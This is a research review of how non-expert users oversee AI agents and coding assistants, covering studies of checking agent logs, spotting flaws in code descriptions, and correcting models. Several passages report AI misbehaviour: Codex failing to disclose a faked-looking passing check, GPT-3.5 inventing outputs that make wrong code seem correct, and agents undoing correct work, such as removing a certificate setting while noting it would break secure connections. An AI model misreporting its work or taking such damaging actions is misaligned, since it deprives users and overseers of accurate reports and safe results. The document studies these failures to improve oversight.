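Users still need to check an agent's result after approving a good plan. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of the 717 runs that had a top-rated plan. Yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

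Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how people check an agent's record, each with 12 participants. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and displays its plan, its individual actions, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could edit the plan or take over the browser whenever they liked. These were the results:

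| Task | Wrong results among completed attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the pizza task's one failure, the participant read and believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetisers section, although the section's heading was on the screen.

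The aquarium task went wrong most often because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The researchers were also lenient in accepting the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that assumption.

These failure rates are for the user and the agent together, so they do not show what share of the errors people overlooked. Supervision failed at more than one step. Some people missed the estimated price, while others saw it but could not get it corrected. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

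### Shortening the record

Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links from each claim to the relevant screenshot.
- The specification display listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside those the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made.

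Participants then judged answers that the agent had already produced. They could always open the full record as well.

| Display | Errors found in wrong answers | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The specification display did best, but it also took the longest. The comparison is weak evidence, because the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 successes out of 23. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder tasks.

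People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement. For the aquarium task, it could show the agent opening the website, collecting the prices and adding them up, as a sensible person would. The reader would have no reason to suspect that one of the prices was a guess.

The full record contains more of the detail needed to find such an error, but few people will read it. The 100 real coding sessions in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) average about 54,000 tokens, or pieces of words, roughly the length of a short novel. A summary is shorter but may leave out the faulty step. On average, participants in the second study liked the full record least, but those whom the researchers asked about checking ranked it as the best display for that purpose.

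A summary also repeats the mistakes in its source. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared their displays by hand but deliberately followed the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the display showed a tick.

### A faster check that missed as many errors

The third study tested an interface meant to combine the advantages of both. The interface kept the full record and added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent that used GPT-5, four with the plain record and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely.

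The researchers report their results as Hedges' g, a measure of how large a difference is compared with the ordinary variation in the data:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with old interface) / standard deviation

The correction J shrinks the result slightly when the sample is small. For example, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

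People found errors faster with the new interface, but the confidence interval for this effect includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. Across all answers, including those that people judged incorrectly, the interface saved only about 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that people wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, a false approval rate of 46%.

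When people missed an error, the new interface raised their average confidence in that judgement from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85). The interval for this effect runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so its size is very uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

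All the participants in the three studies worked for a large technology firm and had some familiarity with agents, so they were not typical lay users. However, the tasks involved reading web pages and doing simple sums, so their background probably helped less than it would have with code. Other features of the third study probably made the false approval rate lower than it would be in everyday use. Half of the answers were wrong, far more than users of a good agent would encounter, and several participants said they wouldn't normally put this much effort into checking.

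### Choices the agent does not mention

Even a careful reader of the record sees only what the agent did and reported. One participant in the third study could check individual facts but could not tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Agents also make choices that affect the result without pointing them out. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from an analysis, which changes who or what the conclusion is about. If the sales manager's agent dropped every week with a missing figure, it might remove the holidays from the forecast.

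Such a choice may be reasonable, but the user can't judge it without knowing about it. The researchers therefore tested whether a second model could find these choices. In one experiment, they made 500 changes to 100 software projects. Each change contradicted the project's written description, but the software still passed all its existing tests, so a user who relied on those tests would not have noticed the change.

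In another test, the models saw the record of each of the 100 real coding sessions up to the point where the user objected to something, and had to identify the choice that led to the objection. The eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 from the raw record. A tool that organised the evidence for them raised most of the scores, but the best was still only 0.52. On average, three of the models found relevant evidence in 67% of sessions in the shortest third and 42% of those in the longest third. The study did not test people, so it does not show whether they would do better, but a lay user would have to find the same evidence in the same long record.

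Sun and colleagues also tried their tool with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, a check of the connection to an online service appeared to succeed because the program had reused an old reply instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed the key problem in none of the five tasks when it worked alone, and in all five when the tool made it review its own records at set points.

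Five selected cases are weak evidence of how often agents leave such things out, but one suggests a better role for lay users than reading logs. The instructions in that case named two measures of success without ranking them. With the tool, Codex noticed this and asked the user, who chose one. A user who could never have found that gap in the record may still be able to answer the question if the agent explains in plain language what each choice would mean.

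## Finding flaws in code from a plain-language description

When people ask an AI system to analyse data, the only account of its work they can follow may be a description of what its program did. Virk and Liu, whose TV sales forecast example appears above, tested whether non-programmers can find flaws in such descriptions. Without seeing the code, ten marketing and sales professionals judged eight analyses of marketing data by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model Meta released in 2024.

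Virk and Liu gave participants favourable conditions for finding flaws. They had checked that each description matched its program, so participants didn't have to question its accuracy. They also told participants repeatedly that the AI often makes mistakes, asked them to look for flaws and offered a bonus for finding them. Overconfidence and lack of motivation are therefore unlikely to explain the flaws participants missed.

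Participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and everyone missed some of the flaws that the paper calls safety-critical, although the danger was to business decisions. Of the flaws found, 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved domain content (marketing and sales), and 40.7% needed neither kind of expertise. The first and last shares add up to more than 100%, so some flaws had technical content but needed no expertise to spot. A reader can ask a sensible question about a technical step without knowing the technique. The shares do not show which kind of flaw is easiest to find, since most of the flaws present may have been technical.

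A study of ten people can give only a rough idea of how often users catch a flaw. If a quarter of such professionals would catch a particular flaw, there is a 6% chance that all ten would miss it (0.75^10). The study also had no comparison group of data analysts, so it can't show how much the participants' lack of training mattered. The researchers relied partly on their own judgment to decide what counted as a flaw, and another analyst might have accepted some simplifications as reasonable. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with a larger group of non-programmers, but several experiments from 2026 provide some of the missing evidence.

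Llama 3.1 is also an old model, and current ones produce better analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), an AI reviewer and people with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields found no major methodological errors in most of the analyses by AI agents. Both worked from structured summaries, so they too could have missed errors in the code. Agents with opposing personas reached different conclusions, although the AI reviewer passed their analyses at similar rates. A user could therefore read a description, correctly find no major flaw in it, and still get a slanted answer.

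### Two flaws of approach

A flaw of approach is a poor choice of method, while a flaw of implementation is a mistake in the code that carries out the method. An accurate description gives the reader a chance to find flaws of approach, such as two of Virk and Liu's examples.

One analysis tested a single price instead of a range. In an invented example, a product costs £6 to make and sells 1,000 units a week at £10, for a profit of £4,000. Each £1 added to the price loses 100 sales, and each £1 taken off gains 100. A program that tests only £9 will predict 1,100 sales and a profit of £3,300, so the manager may conclude that the current price is best. At £13, however, the firm would sell 700 units and make £4,900. The program's arithmetic is right and its description may be accurate, but it tests only one alternative when the manager needs to compare several. Spotting this flaw requires no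 statistics, only the realization that other prices are possible, and five of the ten participants caught it.

Another analysis looked at peaks in sales and ignored holidays. Suppose a shop's sales double in the week before Christmas while an advertising campaign is running. Such an analysis may credit the campaign with the whole increase, and the manager may pay to repeat the campaign in February. Almost anyone in marketing could explain the December peak if asked, but an accurate description of a program that ignores holidays may not mention them either, so the reader has to think of them unprompted.

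### Why omissions are harder to catch

Both flaws are omissions. Like missing conditions in a planner's domain model, they are hard to notice because nothing in the text prompts the reader to object. If a description included the sentence "the program treats December as an ordinary month", a reader would only have to disagree with it.

How hard an omission is to notice probably depends on whether the reader has something to compare the description with. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to improve a plan for a data analysis and then to critique a notebook, which is a document that combines text, code and results. The group had equal numbers of designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, and they did this part of the study without AI help. The analysis concerned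 which employees used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether its use was related to time spent in meetings and on email. The researchers had planted eight defects:

| Planted defect | People who raised it, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Removed employees who had not used Copilot | 14 |
| Used only one measure of adoption | 12 |
| Compared employees only by organisation | 12 |
| Used a bar chart of correlations to inform stakeholders | 8 |
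| Treated a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 5 |
| Used a chart axis that made tiny correlations look large | 3 |
| Code did not do what the text claimed | 0 |
| Write-up never stated that there was no relationship | 0 |

The second and third defects are omissions, yet 12 people raised each of them. The instructions listed the relevant columns of the data, including two other measures of Copilot use and each employee's seniority, so participants could probably find the omissions by checking the plan against that list.

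The last defect is also an omission, and nobody raised it. The correlations were about −0.005, which means practically no relationship, but the write-up explained only what a high or a negative correlation would mean. To notice this, a reader had to find the figures in the output and realise that the text never interpreted them. Some people may have noticed more than they wrote down, since the researchers could count only written objections.

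The kind of document may also affect whether people object to a flaw. Twelve people objected to the removal of non-users when they edited the plan, but only five did when they reviewed the notebook. Some may not have wanted to repeat themselves, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because objections to the single measure and the single grouping were almost as common in the notebook as in the plan.

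Some evidence suggests that omissions aren't always harder to catch than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Physicians probably have a good idea of what a complete message contains, whereas a marketing manager who has never analysed a data set doesn't know what a complete analysis contains. Even with their expertise, the physicians missed most errors of both kinds.

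Some of an AI's choices are nearly impossible to question because the user doesn't know about them. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people without training in data science or chart design who used ChatGPT to make and interpret charts. Two of them got almost identical line charts of film budgets and takings, but with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average in one and the yearly total in the other. The average and the total can move in opposite directions when the number of films changes. If ten films with an average budget of $50 million give way to 40 films with an average of $20 million, the average falls by 60% while the total rises from $500 million to $800 million. The participants were often unaware that ChatGPT was making such decisions for them.

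### Why people did not use what they knew

Virk and Liu conclude that their participants struggled mainly to apply what they knew, or simply to think critically, in an unfamiliar technical setting. That seems plausible. A description of an analysis tends to follow the order of the program, which might group sales by week and then select the highest values. To apply what they know about customers, competitors and the calendar, marketing professionals have to work out which weeks the program would select and whether those weeks have anything in common. A description that named the weeks would save them that effort.

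Some participants' answers also suggested that they did not want to engage with the method and would have preferred charts and findings they could act on.

Outside an experiment, many people would not read the description closely. In the 60 ChatGPT sessions that Lee and colleagues studied, participants made only three attempts to verify the data, although eight of the 20 had expressed some scepticism about the output. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) reports that users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, largely ignored its plain-language summaries of its edits. But Virk and Liu point out that people might detect more errors in their usual work. A manager knows their own company's sales better than a researcher's example. It isn't clear whether this familiarity would make up for less careful reading.

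### Separate steps and listed alternatives

Virk and Liu ran a second survey with 18 people to find out whether a better format would help. One version divided the analysis into clearly separated steps. The other had the same kind of steps but also listed alternatives to the AI's decisions. These were the results for the flaw in the price analysis:

| Format | People who caught the price flaw |
| --- | --- |
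| Original description (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps and alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The gap between 8 and 4 is too weak as evidence to show that steps help and alternatives distract. If the two new formats worked equally well, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 13% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. On other tasks, alternatives did better than steps. Where alternatives did best, the flaws people found were not directly related to them, and the alternatives were often too technical for participants to evaluate. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives may have prompted people to think harder in general.

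In principle, listing alternatives should help most with omissions. If the description of the price analysis listed "test several prices" as an option, the reader would only have to recognise a good idea instead of coming up with it. But this works only if the list contains the right option and the reader can tell that it is better. Only some participants correctly recognised alternatives as improvements, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference. A list may also make people less likely to consider anything that isn't on it.

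In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, some people answered questions about an AI's plan that asked them either to identify assumptions or to imagine a different step. Those who identified assumptions over-relied less than those who imagined a different step, but this was the only statistically significant difference in over-reliance between the groups. When the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, the ranking for accuracy reversed, and people asked about assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with people who got no questions. It is therefore uncertain whether either kind of question helps.

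Larger effects come from a study of a different kind of help. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, had 90 people whose work involved data analysis rate ten claims about visits to an online shop. The study did not require programming experience. Four of the claims were wrong. The ratings ran from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), with these averages:

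| Shown with the claim | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps and results, with errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

When shown no explanation, people rated the wrong claims slightly higher than the correct ones. One wrong claim was that email brought in about 45% of the traffic from visitors aged 45 to 70. The program had failed to select that age group, so the figure was for visitors of all ages. The age filter was missing from the display of steps, so a careful reader could in theory find the error without reading code.

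But the interface had marked the error in red, so the experiment shows that people believe a clear warning. It does not show whether they would have noticed the missing filter themselves. Law and colleagues did not test the same steps without the red marks. In a companion experiment where every claim was correct, adding the steps raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55. Unmarked steps might make wrong claims more convincing too. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested had a similar effect, making people more confident without making them much more accurate.

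The code had a surprisingly large effect, given that 16 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners at coding or had no experience. They may have relied on the output printed beside it, which contained the correct figure for two of the wrong claims.

Plain-language explanations do not reliably help people who can read code either. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and adding explanations did not help overall.

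### What a description cannot reveal

A description of a method leaves out most of the code, so even an expert couldn't find the made-up function in the TV sales example by reading the description. Running the program would usually expose the function, because the program stops when it reaches the call. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming*, over half of the participants at some point got code from Copilot that produced no output, commonly because of runtime errors such as misusing a library function or naming a column that wasn't in the data.

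Silent defects are more troublesome because the program runs and produces a believable answer. Suppose a description includes the step "remove duplicate orders", but some copies of an order number end with a stray space. The program treats them as different orders and counts the sales twice. The sales figure is wrong even though the approach is sound and the description matches the program's intended method.

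People can miss this kind of mismatch even when they are shown the code. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the notebook's text described a cleaning step that its code did not perform. None of the 20 participants, including the five data scientists, pointed this out, although the text and the code were in the same document.

In everyday use, the description may also be wrong, since nobody checks it against the program as Virk and Liu did. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined what Anthropic's model Claude wrote about a software project coded entirely by AI. Its responses were 94.3% accurate when it reported or verified a fact, 91.1% when it explained how an existing part worked, and 79.4% when it proposed a change to the design. Overall, roughly one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. These figures come from responses to someone developing a single project, so descriptions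 written for lay readers could be more or less accurate. An inaccurate description can hide a real flaw or lead a user to request a fix for something that already works.

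## Turning a noticed error into a useful correction

A user who has noticed an error still has to tell the model what to change, and the model has to make the change. Researchers rarely measure these two steps separately, but *INTELLIEXPLAIN* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024) did, in studies where students with little or no programming experience corrected a model's code by chatting with it. The studies are still useful for that reason, although the success rates are now mainly of historical interest because the model was GPT-3.5.

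### Where corrections failed in ordinary chat

Two studies each had ten undergraduate participants. Of the 20 participants, 18 had no database experience and 19 had taken an introductory Python course. They worked on ten questions in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and ten in Python, with five minutes for each. The researchers chose only questions that GPT-3.5 had initially answered wrongly, so every task needed a correction.

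The first group used ordinary chat. In SQL, participants tried to correct the model in 51.5% of conversations, and 38.5% of their corrections were accurate, meaning that they told the model precisely what to fix. Accurate instructions led to working code 60% of the time. The corresponding figures for Python were 65.6%, 42.2% and 94.4%. Multiplying the steps, as in the formula for supervision as a whole, gives an estimate of how often people should have succeeded:

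- SQL: 0.515 × 0.385 × 0.60 ≈ 0.12
- Python: 0.656 × 0.422 × 0.944 ≈ 0.26

Participants succeeded in 10.3% of the SQL tasks and 26.4% of the Python tasks. The match between these results and the estimates is only indicative because the three rates behind the estimates have different units. The first counts conversations, the second counts corrections, and the third covers only one kind of correction. But the rates still show where the process broke down. In Python, the estimate would have risen only from 26% to 28% if the model had carried out every accurate instruction, so most failures came before that step.

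These figures do not include a false approval rate. A participant who offered no correction may have approved the wrong code or given up.

Many corrections were inaccurate because participants did not understand the code. They usually asked for a line-by-line explanation, but half found the explanations too long or complex, and many did not know terms such as "recursion". In roughly a third of the conversations, they asked GPT-3.5 to work through what the program would do, but it sometimes invented a result that matched the expected output, which made wrong code appear to work.

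### Which kinds of correction worked

Participants in the first group corrected the model in four ways, sometimes combining them:

| Kind of correction | How often: SQL | How often: Python | Success: SQL | Success: Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction on what to fix (success if accurate) | 71% | 67% | 60% | 94% |
| The question in other words (success if accurate) | 9% | 4% | None accurate | 1 of 1 |
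| A sample input with the right output | 2% | 15% | 0% | 13% |
| The model's own code, pasted back | 25% | 21% | 11% | 30% |

A good instruction did not require any SQL. For example, one question asked how many countries have Spanish as their predominant language, but the model had apparently looked for official languages. A participant pointed out that "official languages are not necessarily predominant".

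The table makes instructions look more effective than they were because it gives their success rate only when they were accurate, which was about 43% of the time in both languages. If the inaccurate ones never worked, instructions succeeded about 26% of the time in SQL and 40% in Python. Pasting the code back, which takes no understanding, succeeded 11% of the time in SQL and 30% in Python. So in Python, the participants' own diagnoses added much less than the 94% success rate for accurate instructions suggests.

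Accurate instructions did not have to be complete to work, either. Based on the published percentages, only 5 of the 18 accurate Python instructions covered every error in the code, yet 17 led to working code. So in at least 12 cases, the model also fixed an error the participant had not mentioned. In the second study, Yan and colleagues noticed that partial feedback sometimes worked when the program needed a complete rewrite. Some corrections may therefore have helped mainly by making the model try again.

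### A description to compare with the request

The second group used a redesigned interface, which for SQL turned the model's query back into a question worded like the original. In one task, the original question was how many different left-handed winners had taken part in the WTA Championships, a tennis tournament. The restated question added the condition that the winners' opponents were not left-handed. Readers only had to compare the two questions to spot the extra condition.

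For Python, the interface summarised the program in a few sentences. In one task, the program had to find the element at a given position in a list. According to the summary, the program sorted the list first, and the correction was that the list did not need sorting.

The interface also ran the code and displayed the results. Users then accepted the answer or wrote a correction. The model received this correction with its code, the description and four worked examples of how to apply corrections.

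| Step | SQL: chat | SQL: redesign | Python: chat | Python: redesign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations with a correction | 51.5% | 56.7% | 65.6% | 96.7% |
| Corrections that were accurate | 38.5% | 52.8% | 42.2% | 63.9% |
| Accurate instructions that worked | 60.0% | 81.0% | 94.4% | 88.6% |
| Product of the three | 12% | 24% | 26% | 55% |
| Observed success | 10.3% | 21.9% | 26.4% | 51.8% |

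Success roughly doubled in both languages. The paper's results table gives the Python gain as 25.3 points, although one passage gives 29.9. People also worked faster, taking 90 seconds per SQL question instead of 148, and 153 seconds per Python question instead of 181.

The researchers found that the first description for each of the 20 questions matched the code, but only 5 of the 10 SQL descriptions and 7 of the 10 Python descriptions revealed the error. In a larger check of 30 wrong programs in each language, 20 of the Python descriptions revealed the error. One SQL description did not match its code, and 15 of the other 29 revealed the error.

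Anyone relying on the descriptions alone can find only the errors they reveal. For example, GPT-3.5 linked two tables by the wrong columns in one query, and a restated question is too short to show which columns a query uses for this. A longer description would reveal more, but the first group had struggled with long explanations. Missing details in the descriptions explain only part of the failures in SQL, where the success rate was 21.9%, less than half of what the descriptions allowed.

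### What produced the improvement

Only the second group saw the results of running the code, so the comparison does not show how much the descriptions helped. The results probably mattered most in Python, where participants could compare them with the expected outputs and see when the program was wrong. This may explain why the share of conversations with a correction rose from 66% to 97% in Python. In SQL, where participants had no expected result to compare with, the share rose only from 52% to 57%.

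The descriptions probably helped people work out what to write, since corrections became more accurate in both languages. In interviews, seven of the ten participants said they looked at the results first in Python and used them to decide whether to study the description. All ten said they relied on the descriptions to correct SQL. A third group that saw the results without the descriptions would have properly tested whether the descriptions helped.

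The worked examples are another difference between the groups. They may explain some of the increase, from 60% to 81%, in how often accurate SQL instructions worked.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported p-values suggest. The paper gives p-values of 0.042 for the gain in SQL and 0.021 for the gain in Python. These values are consistent with one-sided tests, which consider only whether the new interface is better. Two-sided tests would give about 0.085 and 0.042, so the SQL gain would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values also fit a comparison of ten matched pairs better than a comparison of two separate groups of ten people. If the pairs were the ten questions, the test provides little evidence about whether other participants would benefit.

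Finally, the analysis leaves out tasks that participants skipped because they did not understand the question. In Python, the chat group skipped 8 tasks for this reason and the second group skipped 15. Counting them as failures would reduce the Python gain to about 20 points.

### Why corrections are vague

People may see that something is wrong without being able to explain it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users for *Feedback by Design*, and several had trouble putting a problem into words. Many repeated the request, started a new chat or did the work themselves. Some of the five inexperienced users did not know they could give the model feedback. One experienced user complained that the coding tool Cursor "takes your command as law" instead of asking for clarification.

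How often people correct a model depends on the setting and on how researchers count. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, only about 4% of which contained feedback. *PersonaForge* (2026), which searched for phrases typically used in corrections, found them in 38.7% of sessions in which users sent an agent more than one message. About 7,000 of these corrections were about lost context, such as the agent forgetting something, 2,100 were about a wrong approach, and only 316 were about made-up information. Users don't need technical knowledge to tell that an agent has forgotten what they said. The low number for made-up information could mean that agents seldom invent things or that users seldom notice when they do.

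Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a better interface leads to better feedback. Twenty people completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with a modified version that let them comment on highlighted passages and open a panel with clarifying questions from the model. With the modified version, 91% of feedback messages were specific about what to change, compared with 66% with ordinary ChatGPT, and 58% referred to the goal of the task, compared with 32%.

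Participants felt that they expressed themselves better too, but the share of clearly worded messages rose only from 78% to 85%, which could be due to chance. Their messages were more than twice as long, and nine of the 20 felt that they still bore the burden of giving the right feedback. They rated the finished texts almost the same, at 3.91 out of 5 compared with 3.87. They were also writing about their own experiences, which they knew better than the model did, whereas a non-programmer who objects to a piece of code doesn't have that advantage.

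In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), a model rewrote Python's error messages for programmers of varying skill. The programmers found the new messages easier to read, but the messages did not reliably help them fix more errors or fix them faster.

People who can program often leave out the fix as well. *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025) finds that students' comments on faulty programs were mostly correct, but slightly fewer than half included a way to fix the code. This may matter less when the comments go to a capable model, which can work out the fix from a description of the error.

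### What newer models do with good corrections

Models have long been able to use accurate feedback. In *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played an expert who compared a program with the correct solution and commented on it. Over ten rounds of this feedback, the success rate of a 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 46% to 92.5%.

The comments can also be short. Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, gave ten models one-sentence summaries of programming problems, which left out important details. A simulated user who knew the solution then commented on each attempt. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models' programs passed these shares of the tests on average:

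| Feedback | Tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| The model criticises its own work | 27% |
| The user rephrases the question | 18% |
| One sentence | 61% |
| Suggested changes to the code | 63% |
| A paragraph | 66% |

One well-informed sentence was almost as useful as a paragraph. Rephrasing the problem worked badly here, as it had for the students who used ordinary chat. On another set of problems, though, it worked slightly better than a single sentence. Pan and colleagues suggest that models may sometimes recognise a well-known problem from the new wording.

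Sample outputs may also be more useful than the students' 13% success rate suggests. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) had an agent write regular expressions (patterns for matching text) for 30 tasks. The agent solved 90% of the tasks within four turns when it received examples that its pattern wrongly matched or missed, compared with 23% when the feedback contained only the error. However, a program that could check each pattern chose the examples, and a lay user might not think of the ones that matter.

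Models can now fix many errors without the user's help. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) found that reasoning models kept improving as they received error messages and test results. The models had much more trouble fixing faulty logic than errors that stop a program from running. Faulty logic is therefore likely to make up a larger share of the errors left for the user, and a beginner may find it hard to explain.

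### When the user is wrong

More than half of the corrections in the ordinary chat study were inaccurate, so how models respond to mistaken ones matters. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, models did fairly well when the simulated user wrongly called a program correct or incorrect, but such a comment can still contain useful details about the task. A confident diagnosis that points to the wrong part of the program is more dangerous.

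Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, tested models on 538 faulty Python programs, giving each model a correct diagnosis in one condition and a wrong one in another. With the wrong diagnosis, the share of programs that passed all tests fell from 96% to 85% for GPT-5.3 Codex and from 90% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The three open models did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. Yet the models usually identified the wrong diagnosis as wrong when the researchers asked about it separately.

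These diagnoses were written to sound like a senior developer, expressed no doubt, and named specific parts of the code. A beginner's complaint would usually be vaguer, which might leave the model freer to find the real error. The models also used little or no reasoning. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that more reasoning would not help, but when they tested this, most models used up the 5,000-token limit before writing any code, so a model with a higher limit might do better.

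Even a model that reasons well may accept a user's wrong suggestion. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability problems and found only a weak link between how well they normally reasoned and how well they resisted such suggestions. Some of the best performers became highly vulnerable when the suggestion came with a plausible argument written by a model. A lay user could easily supply such an argument by pasting in another chatbot's answer.

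Sometimes an agent cannot check whether a complaint is justified. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) created 365 tasks in which correct work, either the agent's own or work it had taken over, was blamed for a later problem. The agent could not access the facts that would have settled the matter, so it should have left the work alone and asked for more evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%.

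In one task, a manager blamed a website's certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement certificate and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed the setting anyway. Three other models kept the setting and asked for the certificate provider to check.

Mao and colleagues then told agents not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check themselves. This reduced the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 combined. But every complaint in these tasks was false, so the experiment does not show how many valid complaints the rule would block. Lay users often have no evidence that an agent can check. If the sales manager objects that the December forecast looks too low, an agent that insists on such evidence may leave a real error in place. It could instead ask the manager what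 the company usually sells in December.

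## Checking code by examples, tests and visible results

A user who cannot read code can still run a program and compare the result with what they already know. Interfaces vary in how much they help with this comparison. Some show only the result, some select revealing examples, and some show readable intermediate steps linked to the code.

### Looking at the result

Users most often check code by looking at its result. In vibe coding (building software by prompting a model), the user makes a request, tries out the result and refines the request. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, notes that people often reduce or skip line-by-line code review. Users of GridBook, a spreadsheet that turned English requests into formulas, could see both the formula and its result. According to HackerNoon's *Beyond The Final Answer*, they still relied heavily on "eyeballing" the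 result.

Users can catch an error at a glance when it makes the output look odd. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a journalist with a table listing each astronaut's hours in space and missions. The journalist asks for the average mission length. The program counts missions by counting the letters "STS", which appear only in the names of Space Shuttle missions. Astronauts who never flew on the shuttle get an empty cell, so the journalist notices something is wrong.

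The same mistake also produces errors that nobody would notice at a glance. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on one shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission. The program counts only the shuttle mission, so it gives an average of 3,307 hours per mission instead of 1,653.5. A user who repaired only the empty cells would leave that figure in place.

*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* shows how people check a more visual result. Direct manipulation means changing a program's output through menus, buttons and sliders while the tool updates the code to match. The 18 participants each used three tools to reproduce three published maps, one map per tool, with up to 30 minutes per map. Two thirds were data journalists, and half had little or no experience with JavaScript, the language of the programs.

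| Tool | Finished the map | Median time | Reported workload (0–20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menus and sliders | 18 of 18 | 5 min 17 s | 4.3 |
| Menus and sliders, plus prompts | 18 of 18 | 7 min 11 s | 4.9 |
| GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 | 9 of 18 | over 30 min | 10.0 |

When participants could use either menus or prompts to Copilot, they made only about 6% of their edits by prompting. Each menu edit made a small change whose effect appeared immediately, so participants knew which action had caused it. A prompt to Copilot, by contrast, could fix one feature and remove another.

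These success rates are better evidence of how well participants could make a map than of how well they could check one. Participants had a picture of the finished map to compare with, which users seldom have, and the researcher told them what was missing if they declared a map finished too early. The gap between the tools has also probably narrowed. In July 2026, the researchers gave the same three tasks to Claude Code, which completed two without help. On the third, it could not display the map well enough to check its own work, and one of the researchers had to point out a wrongly styled layer and an incorrect data transformation.

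Participants judged correctness mainly by looking at the map, which could mislead them. One asked for a map coloured by the Democrats' lead in each area, but the model used the total number of votes. The map looked plausible, and the participant, an experienced programmer, did not notice the error. The tool's menus also showed the model's changes, which helped other participants catch similar mistakes. One who had asked for intervals of 0.25 saw from the menu that the model had selected "Equal Interval" instead.

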